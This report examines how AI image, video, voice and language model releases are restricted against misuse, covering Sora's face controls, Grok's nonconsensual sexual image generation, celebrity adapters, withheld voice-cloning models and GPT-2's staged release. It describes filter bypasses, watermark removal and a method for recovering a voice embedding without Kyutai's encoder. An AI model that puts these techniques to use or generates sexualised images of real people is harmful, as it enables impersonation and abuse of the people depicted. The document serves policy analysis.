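A voice-cloning service needs a recording to copy a voice, but an image generator can often draw a famous person from the name alone because its training data contained many pictures of them. To draw a private person, it usually needs a photograph from the user. Companies that host image and video generators control the use of real faces in three ways. They refuse prompts about named people, refuse or restrict uploaded photographs of faces, or let a person enroll their own face and decide who may use it.

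### Names and uploads

A service that refuses to depict named people checks the prompt before generating anything. It can compare the words with a list of names, or use a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) to detect requests for public figures. These checks do little for people outside public life, but those people also need them less, since an unknown person's name gives the model no information about their face.

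Users can try to get round a name filter by describing the person instead. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried this in autumn 2025 on Sora, OpenAI's video app. The Decoder reports that Sora blocked prompts containing "Zelensky" but at least once produced a lookalike from the words "Ukrainian war chief". NewsGuard couldn't repeat the result in mid-October with several accounts, so either OpenAI had fixed the gap or the first result was due to chance. A check on the finished video can catch some of these cases, because the face is recognisable whatever the prompt.

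A service that restricts uploads checks each photograph when it arrives and refuses any that contain a realistic face. The service doesn't need to identify the person, so the rule protects private individuals as well as celebrities. But it also stops users from editing their own portraits and wedding pictures.

OpenAI's 2022 image generator, DALL-E 2, at first rejected attempts to imitate public figures and uploads that contained realistic faces, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). Some users got past the restriction by editing a face in sections.

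In September 2022 OpenAI told DALL-E users, who still needed an invitation, that they could now upload and edit faces. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes the company as saying that it had improved its filters against sexual, political and violent content and built new ways to detect misuse. DALL-E had previously refused any upload with a realistic face, but now the outcome depended on what the user did with the face. The content policy still required the consent of anyone in an uploaded picture, though Creative Bloq doubted that OpenAI could enforce this. The same Creative Bloq article suggests that competition from less restricted rivals such as Stable Diffusion influenced the decision. This is the writer's guess, but it is plausible because anyone could download Stable Diffusion by then.

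### Enrolling a face in Sora

Three years later, OpenAI went back to refusing most real faces. It launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora at launch refused text prompts for public figures, restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people, and accepted no video uploads. It also blocked videos of real people in general, except for users who had enrolled through cameos, a feature that OpenAI later renamed characters.

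Enrollment and use went as follows:

1. The user recorded a short video of their face in the app and followed a series of instructions. The app scanned the face and ran a liveness check, which is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera.
2. The user chose who could use the likeness: nobody else, friends, or everyone on Sora.
3. When a permitted user wrote a prompt for a video of that person, classifiers checked the prompt and could refuse it.
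4. After generation, further software checked the video frames and a transcript of the speech. OpenAI applied extra filters to videos of real people, covering nudity, graphic violence and material useful for fraud.
5. The person in the video could see it, even if its maker had only saved a draft, and could delete or report it. They could also withdraw permission at any time.

Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, told TIME (2025) that it had bypassed Sora's protections against impersonation within 24 hours. The bypass cast doubt on the liveness check because it showed that enrollment did not prove a user's identity. However, the company profits from concern about deepfakes, and its success doesn't show how often an ordinary impostor would succeed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some users also got around the limits on public figures within hours of the launch.

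OpenAI tested its content filters by running thousands of prompts written to defeat them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The filters blocked 98.4% of the resulting sexual videos that used a person's likeness, and they let through 97.6% of harmless videos in the same category. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of getting past the filters, a user would have an even chance of at least one success after about 43 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and on a hosted service OpenAI can penalise the account well before then. The system card gives no comparable error rates for impostors at enrollment or for the filter on public figures.

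At first, people who consented to appear in Sora videos could decide who used their likeness but had almost no control over what those users made with it, according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*. OpenAI then added settings for this, and by March 2026 a user could turn on stricter ones that limited major changes to their appearance and stopped others from putting them in embarrassing situations.

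People who had never enrolled had to rely on the general filters. The actor Bryan Cranston alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA, to possible abuses. The union later welcomed OpenAI's response, but its national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had earlier told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). The dead can't enroll or complain. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* recounts that OpenAI paused the use of Martin Luther King's likeness after users made disrespectful videos of him, but left the likenesses of other historical figures available. OpenAI said families should have control over the likenesses of public figures, but that there were also strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures.

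OpenAI later relaxed its upload rule a second time. In *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), OpenAI announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after declaring that they had the consent of everyone shown. The people in the photographs no longer had to enroll themselves. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those of enrolled people, but the declaration was only self-attestation, the method that had failed in voice cloning.

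The day after the new rule, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close Sora to save computing power and concentrate on other work. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API.

The case for enrollment is that it gives the subject continuing control. Someone who records consent for a cloned voice agrees once, and the customer then has the voice. A Sora user could withdraw permission months later, and could inspect what other people had made with their likeness. Withdrawing permission didn't recall videos that others had already downloaded, and NewsGuard removed the visible watermark from a Sora video in under four minutes with free tools. But withdrawal did stop further generation, which no one can do for an adapter already on other people's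 computers.

However, enrollment is only as effective as the blocks on requests that bypass it. OpenAI's blocks on names and photographs protected people who never enrolled, and OpenAI could have kept those blocks without offering enrollment. Enrollment gave people who wanted to appear in videos a legitimate way to do so, which made a strict default easier to maintain. The blocks and permissions applied only within Sora, so someone who wanted to misuse a stranger's photograph could use a different service.

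### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes users undressing children in pictures and placing them in sexual positions. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, other targets included women, celebrities and politicians, and users altered ordinary photographs that people had posted online.

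The most widely cited estimate of the volume is 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The total includes 23,000 images of children. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of similar material on the message board 4chan, repeats the estimate. Vergnolle gives the 23,000 as a minimum, but it is part of the same estimate, and the true number could be lower or higher.

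Cui and colleagues found 24,105 explicit items in 41 days, or fewer than 600 a day, on a 4chan board where people request such images. The comparison is loose, because "sexualised" is a wider category than "explicit" and the board is only one of many places where people share such pictures. But a difference of more than 400 times suggests that convenience matters a great deal. On X, a stranger could find a photograph, have Grok alter it and publish the result without leaving the network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Open-weight image models had been available for more than three years, but using them required a suitable computer and some patience.

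OpenAI was restricting uploads of realistic faces on Sora in the same months, so xAI had a working example of a stricter rule. After the outcry, xAI pledged to improve its safeguards. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. This finding doesn't establish how much of the material users made after the pledge, since xAI could have tightened its generator without deleting old output.

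Some of the pressure on xAI came from its distributors. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the images. Public authorities acted more slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle treats the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. A separate EU ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, did not take effect until early December 2026, the week of her article.

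In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, ten months after the uproar. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns the business (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful. The states also claim that xAI designed one of Grok's modes to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If that is right, the images resulted partly from a product decision, and better filters alone would not have fixed the problem. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

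Minnesota went further and banned apps and websites that let users make such images, from 1 August 2026. xAI challenged the law and at first failed to stop it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reports that xAI had blocked enforcement by October.

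### Adapters trained on real people

Regulators can find xAI more easily than they can find people who run open-weight models at home. These users face none of the controls described so far, and they can train a model to generate someone's face from a few photographs.

Ruiz and colleagues published DreamBooth in August 2022. Within three months, outsiders were using it or a similar technique to make models that copied real people's faces, and sharing them for anyone to download. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022 and received its first upload tagged "Celebrity" that month.

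To measure how far the practice had spread by the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect every model variant that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 variants, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Some of the most popular models were trained on about 200 photographs, though 20 can be enough. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

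The count relies on creators' own tags and misses anything shared privately, so it is probably too low. The download figure is harder to interpret as a measure of users or images, because some people never open a file they download and others make thousands of images with it.

Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand 15,349 of the more widely used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight image model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 of them imitated an identifiable person, including about 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of the variants that imitated a person, 96% targeted women. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

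A small group of accounts uploaded many of the celebrity models on Civitai. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could slow the supply by banning the most active uploaders.

### What hosting sites prohibit

Civitai and Hugging Face already had rules about real people when Hawkins and colleagues did their study. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, but it hosted almost 200 of the variants that imitated real people. None of the model descriptions in the study mentioned consent.

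Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly require their consent for models that depict them. An uploader could therefore train a model to produce explicit images of an actress and advertise it with a non-suggestive picture of her. Civitai was much stricter about children. The researchers found no models designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, so it could evidently screen uploads when it made this a priority.

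Payment companies helped change Civitai's policy on depicting real adults. The site first stopped creators from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned models of real people. According to a copy of the announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), the ban also covers private individuals and entirely innocent pictures, and was a condition for continuing talks with payment partners. Civitai also cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, announced a "temporary" restriction on celebrity models soon afterwards, also under pressure from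 payment companies.

Users responded by copying the banned models to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort that saved more than 5,000 of them. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about seven times as many on Civitai five months earlier, so most of the collection may not have moved in that first wave. But the volunteers probably saved the popular models first, and those accounted for a disproportionate share of the use.

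*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people. Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers read as a possible sign that sharing had moved there from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show what was normal before it. Individual posts suggest that the ban inconvenienced users but didn't stop determined ones. One user complained in July that the community now had to make its own private adapters and that he couldn't find any for two celebrities. Guides shared in the community had download links to 156 adapters of 141 famous women.

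By early 2026, an archive site was keeping banned models available after their original hosts had deleted them. Cui and colleagues found that almost all the explicit models shared on the 4chan board they studied came through this one site, and that 63% of the models on it had been deleted from their original host at least once. They conclude that hosts should concentrate on preventing publication, because deletion comes too late.

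Open-weight models, which users can download, also dominated on that board, though users posted links to Grok and Meta AI as well. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had produced each item. It attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but users have fine-tuned it to produce explicit videos.

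Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets on the board, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference is that one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. The classifier that separated celebrities from other people was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. But Cui and colleagues give a convincing technical reason for a shift towards non-celebrities. An adapter needs about 20 good photographs, which favours celebrities as targets, while newer tools can undress or animate a person from one photograph. This makes a ban like Civitai's less effective. A host can delete an adapter trained on an actress, but if someone uses a general video model to animate a single photograph of a classmate, there is no adapter of her to delete.

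## Voice models withheld in whole or in part

The 4chan users could run Stable Diffusion and Wan at home because the developers had published the weights. Several speech developers have instead withheld all or part of their models. Google, Microsoft and Meta published papers about models that clone voices but did not release the models, and OpenAI let only selected customers clone voices with Voice Engine. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, published a speech model without the part that turns a recording into a voice. Microsoft later released a cloning model in full, then tried to withdraw it after eleven days.

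### Papers without models

In June 2018, Jia and colleagues at Google described a system that needed about 5 seconds of speech to copy a person's voice. They warned that people could use it to impersonate others without consent, so they tested how easily software could recognise the copies. They enrolled ten real speakers and a synthetic version of each in a speaker verification system and checked whether it could tell the twenty voices apart. Its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 2.86%. The copies usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the real speaker and above 0.7 with other copies of the same speaker. Jia and colleagues concluded that the copies resembled the speakers but not closely enough to be mistaken for them.

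Detection was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the software had examples of the fakes to compare with. A bank that has enrolled only the real customer has no such examples. When Jia and colleagues enrolled only real speakers, the software usually matched each copy to the person it imitated. The equal error rate was about 5% for audiobook readers.

Google released no code with the paper, and Jia and colleagues didn't give misuse as the reason. A year later Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, published his own implementation. In his thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019), which he defended in late June, he wrote that he had found no other public implementation as of May. Synced (2019) reported that his toolbox let anyone clone a voice from 5 seconds of audio.

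One student could do this because most of the work was already public. Jemine points out that Google's system combined three methods from its earlier papers, and he could adapt open versions of the synthesizer and the vocoder other programmers had put online. He did not have the private collection of voice searches on which Google had trained its speaker encoder. In Google's own experiments, listeners rated the copies 3.03 out of 5 for similarity when the encoder had learned from that collection, but 2.54 when it had learned from about 8,400 speakers in public collections. Jemine trained his encoder on the same public collections, so his copies were probably worse than Google's. He ran no formal listening test, which he said was beyond his means, but he noticed pauses in odd places.

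In the VALL-E paper, published on 5 January 2023, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft warned that people might use the model to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* adds two conditions for using such a model on real people's voices: a procedure to ensure that the speaker approves, and a second model to detect the synthetic speech. Microsoft released neither the code nor the weights.

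Programmers outside Microsoft started to rebuild VALL-E almost at once. The first files in *VALL-E* (enhuiz, 2023), a GitHub user's code repository, date from 11 January, six days after the paper. But users had to supply their own speech data and train the model themselves, and few volunteers could match the amount of speech that Microsoft had used. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024), an attempt to train the design on smaller datasets, stresses that such systems are difficult to implement. Some volunteers also shared Microsoft's concern about abuse, and published training code but refused to provide a well-trained model.

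On 14 August 2023, another GitHub user, Plachtaa (2023), did release a trained version of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual successor to VALL-E. It clones a voice from 3 to 10 seconds of speech, speaks English, Chinese and Japanese, and runs on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Plachtaa and the other developers also built a graphical interface for people uncomfortable with code. They gave no similarity scores, so it is unclear how close the model comes to the quality of Microsoft's.

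Meanwhile, Meta had announced Voicebox and withheld it too. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on 16 June that neither the model nor the code would be public. According to The Stack, Voicebox could copy a voice from a 2-second sample. Meta told The Independent that it was withholding the model "because of the potential risks of misuse". It also published a paper on a detector that could distinguish real speech from Voicebox's output.

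Meta trained Voicebox to fill gaps in recordings (Le, Vyas et al., 2023). Given the full transcript and the audio around a gap, the model generates the missing speech. To clone a voice, the user supplies a sample and treats the new sentence as the gap. Because the model can use the audio on both sides, it can also replace a few words in the middle of a genuine recording. For some kinds of fraud, such an edit may be worse than cloning a whole speech, since most of the recording would be authentic.

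### What the public was missing

When Microsoft withheld VALL-E and Meta withheld Voicebox, outsiders could already clone voices from a few seconds of speech, but not as well. YourTTS, a 2021 model, was available to download, and Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with it. Le and colleagues then compared Voicebox with VALL-E. The scores below are for audiobook readers whose voices were not in the training data. Similarity was measured with an automatic speaker-recognition model.

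| Model | Public access in June 2023 | Similarity | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | Weights | 0.337 | 7.7% |
| VALL-E | Paper only | 0.580 | 5.9% |
| Voicebox | Paper only | 0.681 | 1.9% |
| Real recordings | | 0.754 | 2.2% |

Human listeners also noticed the difference, rating YourTTS 3.45 out of 5 for similarity, almost a full point below VALL-E. In Meta's tests across six languages, Voicebox scored 0.481 for similarity and YourTTS scored 0.335.

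VALL-E's advantage was much smaller on the mostly British speakers in Microsoft's second test, where listeners rated it only 0.11 points above YourTTS. The test favoured YourTTS, which had trained on most of those speakers. On the eleven speakers new to both models, VALL-E scored 0.389 with a 3-second sample, compared with 0.331 for YourTTS and 0.528 for real recordings. For these speakers, the model Microsoft withheld was better than the open one but still far from convincing.

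Its successor, VALL-E 2, did not have this weakness on these tests. Microsoft reports that its copies scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity on both test sets. A copy can score higher on similarity because it follows the sample closely, while a person's voice may vary between recordings. Microsoft called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and had no plans to give the public access.

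### Voice Engine

OpenAI built its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, so it had one at about the same time as Microsoft. It released the model's functions one at a time. In September 2023 OpenAI began using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies, in voices made with professional actors. In November it offered preset voices to software developers. Late that year it let a small group of partners test cloning from a 15-second sample, and it announced this preview to the public on 29 March 2024.

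OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes the serious risks of copying people's voices, especially in an election year. OpenAI wanted a public discussion before deciding whether to release the technology widely. Its partners had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and they could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

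The restriction could keep Voice Engine from people who would benefit from it. One group of partners, doctors at a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They took their sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. A model that needed half an hour of studio speech would have been useless to her. OpenAI's present procedure might also exclude her, because it requires the speaker to read a consent phrase aloud, which someone in her position may no longer be able to do.

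OpenAI said in 2024 that any broad release of voice cloning should include a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices users could not copy. By October 2026, it had introduced a consent recording but still limited cloning to eligible customers. The voice sample by then needed only 5 seconds of speech.

When OpenAI announced the preview, Jemine's toolbox had been public for almost five years and Plachtaa's model for seven months. Both worked with shorter samples than Voice Engine, but sample length is a poor measure of quality. Neither of OpenAI's 2024 accounts gives a similarity score, so outsiders can't tell how much better Voice Engine was than the models they could download.

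OpenAI said in June 2024 that GPT-4o, a general model that processes speech directly, created new risks in voice generation, and that it would limit the model to preset voices as well.

### A model without its encoder

On 3 July 2025, Kyutai released the weights of Kyutai TTS, an English and French text-to-speech model that takes its voice from a 10-second sample. Kyutai wrote that it was not releasing the voice-cloning capability directly, "to prevent abuse".

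Kyutai published the speech model and ready-made embeddings for hundreds of voices, mostly from public research recordings, but withheld the encoder that turns a voice sample into an embedding. Users could choose any of the published voices but had no direct way to add a new one. Kyutai invited people who wanted more variety to donate their voices. It could withhold the encoder alone because the encoder is separate from the speech model, as in Google's 2018 system. Microsoft could not have split VALL-E this way because it has no separate voice encoder.

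Kyutai rejected watermarking for two reasons. Users of an open model can easily switch off the code that adds the watermark, and in Kyutai's early experiments, passing the audio through Mimi, its own audio codec, removed every watermark used by existing speech systems. This is plausible, because a codec saves space by discarding details that listeners don't notice, and an inaudible watermark consists of such details. The experiments came before ElevenLabs adopted SynthID, so they don't show whether SynthID would survive.

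Without the encoder, cloning a voice takes considerably more skill, but it is still possible in principle. Suppose an attacker has a recording $a$ of the victim and its transcript $t$. The speech model assigns a probability to the recording for any embedding $v$, so the attacker can search for the embedding that makes the recording most likely:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v \; \log p_\theta(a \mid t, v).$$

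The attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and adjusts only $v$, using the same method that developers use for training. The resulting $v$ might fit the noise and rhythm of that one recording too closely and produce poor speech on new sentences. A more ambitious attacker could train a replacement encoder, since Kyutai's voice collection includes recordings and their embeddings. Either way, the attacker has to write and test software, which most people who want to fake a phone call would not do.

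People who wanted to clone a voice also had easier options, because anyone could already download CSM, Chatterbox and Dia. Kyutai compared its own model with these and others on 15 English news articles, measuring how closely each copied a voice. Kyutai TTS scored 77.1, CSM 82.5, Chatterbox 70.3, Dia 69.7, and the better of two ElevenLabs models 57.4. Kyutai had an interest in this comparison, but the result weakens the case for its policy, because CSM scored higher than the model Kyutai was protecting. Withholding the encoder meant only that Kyutai didn't add to the good cloning tools already available.

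Six months later, Kyutai changed its approach. Its *Text-to-speech* describes Pocket TTS, a January 2026 model that users can run on their own computers to clone a voice from any audio sample. It has 100 million parameters, about a sixteenth of the number in the earlier model's name, Kyutai TTS 1.6B. According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the model generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air's processor and doesn't need a graphics card. The software can also save a cloned voice as a file that loads quickly and, like a face adapter, can be shared without the original sample.

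Kyutai put the cloning weights behind an access form on Hugging Face and offered everyone else a version without cloning. It prohibited cloning a voice without "explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai does not explain in its overview or documentation why it now allowed cloning. One possible reason is competition from other open models, since withholding the encoder had put Kyutai's users at a disadvantage while depriving others of little.

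The form soon became optional because OpenEnsemble, a software project, published a copy of the English cloning weights, *pocket-tts*, so that its own users could install the model more easily. This was legal because Kyutai had published the weights under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone redistribute them with credit. OpenEnsemble repeats the ban on cloning without consent, but anyone can download the copy without identifying themselves or agreeing to anything. A stricter licence would have given Kyutai grounds to ask Hugging Face to remove the copy.

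Kyutai's ban also depends on users' judgement. Kyutai's documentation lists projects that use Pocket TTS, including one that lets players of the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* talk to any named character "with their original voice". Actors recorded those voices, and the list doesn't show whether they agreed to this use.

### A model withdrawn after eleven days

Microsoft had not released VALL-E or VALL-E 2 to the public, but it released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model, intended for podcasts and other long recordings, could clone voices and generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers.

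Microsoft removed the VibeVoice code on 5 September after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", which was research (*VibeVoice*, 2025). It didn't describe the misuse or say how common it was. It had warned in general terms about impersonation, fraud and disinformation. For VALL-E, it had recommended a procedure for speaker approval, but this is difficult to impose on a model that people run themselves.

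Microsoft disabled the online demonstration of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but continued to link to its weights. Users had copied the code during the eleven days before Microsoft withdrew it, and the permissive MIT licence allowed them to republish it. Volunteers were soon maintaining their own version on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub and could try to delete copies there, but it can't delete those on private computers or other companies' sites.

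Removing the code probably still had some effect. Anyone who heard about VibeVoice in October had to find an unofficial version and decide whether to trust it, and could no longer try the model on Microsoft's demonstration page. The removal made little difference to people who had already installed the software, including those whose behaviour had prompted the withdrawal.

Microsoft was more cautious with the next version, VibeVoice-Realtime, which it released on 3 December 2025. The model has half a billion parameters and starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Like Kyutai in July, Microsoft published the model but chose the voices itself. It supplied preset voices, then on 16 December added experimental ones in nine more languages and eleven more English styles, and promised more. But the older VibeVoice was still in circulation, so people who wanted to clone a voice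 had little reason to switch.

### Open voice models in late 2026

In November 2026, the American company Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini, a voice-cloning model. Antipov (2026), in *Клонирование голоса перебралось в телефон*, reports that it can run entirely in a phone's web browser. On a Google Pixel 9, speech starts in less than 570 milliseconds. The model needs only a sample of the voice, without further training, and supports 43 languages. Zyphra published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution.

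The user can adjust the speed, volume and emotion of a voice, make it whisper, or change its apparent age and accent. The model can also replace sections of speech it has already generated while preserving the speaker's manner, which resembles Voicebox's editing feature from 2023. In Zyphra's tests on 55 sets of recordings, speech-recognition software mistranscribed 6.71% of the words on average. Voicebox's figure was 1.9%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Voicebox's comes from English audiobooks, while Zyphra tested many languages and included recordings from everyday settings.

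The model was also cheap enough for a small company to train and give away. According to Antipov, Zyphra used 112 H100 graphics processors for about two and a half days, or roughly 6,700 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the training cost about $20,000, not counting salaries, data and earlier experiments.

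## Language models released in stages or to researchers only

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues any text a user supplies, but released only the smallest of its four versions. Two students with borrowed computers got round this restriction seven years before Zyphra gave away its voice model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social-media posts, and spam and phishing. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, so anyone who wanted a convincing fake would need only a few tries.

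| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May. Larger models wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each size before publishing the next. It also considered what others could build, and by May it believed that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model.

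### What OpenAI learned between the stages

OpenAI shared the larger models with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract, which barred partners from passing the model on and required them to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

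The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group of readers, 72% found hand-picked stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a later study, where no one selected the best stories, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model's stories a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model's 6.72 and the largest model's 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two as a reason to release the largest. But the researchers also found that the largest model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs rather than its average ones, and a propagandist who checks text before posting it would use the best outputs.

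Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. Each copy soon reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of its sources, with occasional lapses. The white supremacist version once produced text calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos quoted that view to refute it.

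OpenAI built its own detectors of model-written text. The first, which relied on the frequency of words and word pairs, correctly classified 88% of passages when the text came from the smallest model but only 74% when it came from the largest. Guessing would have scored 50%. For the November release, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but isn't designed to write it, and reached about 95% accuracy on the largest model's output.

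That figure comes from favourable conditions. The test passages were 510 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and accuracy fell to about 90% at 70 words, which is still longer than many social-media posts. Results also depended on the sampling method, the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. Some detectors trained on text from one sampling method did no better than guessing on text from another, though training on a suitable mixture helped. In an earlier test, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut a detector's accuracy to 76%.

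Half of the test passages were synthetic, also far from ordinary conditions. As with speaker checks, most alarms can be false when fakes are rare. If 1% of posts are synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time for both synthetic and human posts, about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. With 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about one in eleven. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

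OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns for signs of abuse. It found people discussing misuse, especially just after the February publicity, but no code or working scheme. They seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't detect governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The search therefore suggests only that amateurs had not quickly turned the smaller models into tools for spam or propaganda. It can't show what they would have done with the largest model if it had been released in February.

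### OpenGPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to publicly threaten OpenAI's release schedule. In June 2019, he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, and Google had lent him the main computing power for free.

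OpenAI staff talked to him and helped him test the model, which turned out to be much worse than theirs. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's copy 43.79. Leahy's *Addendum* concedes that the copy probably wrote worse text than even the smallest GPT-2. He decided not to release it, mainly because a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, had convinced him that AI developers needed a norm of caution before more dangerous systems arrived.

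Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went ahead. They published the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August 2019, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, report that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They worked as follows:

1. They took the published code of Grover, a model for generating fake news that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study defences. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of its settings.
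2. They rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished training data from its description. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, then removed Wikipedia, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents.
3. They trained the model on Google's processors, which Google again provided free.

Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that the computing for one training run was worth about $50,000. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, gives a total of $500,000. The students had trained ten models with different settings, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone who skipped the experiments and would wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

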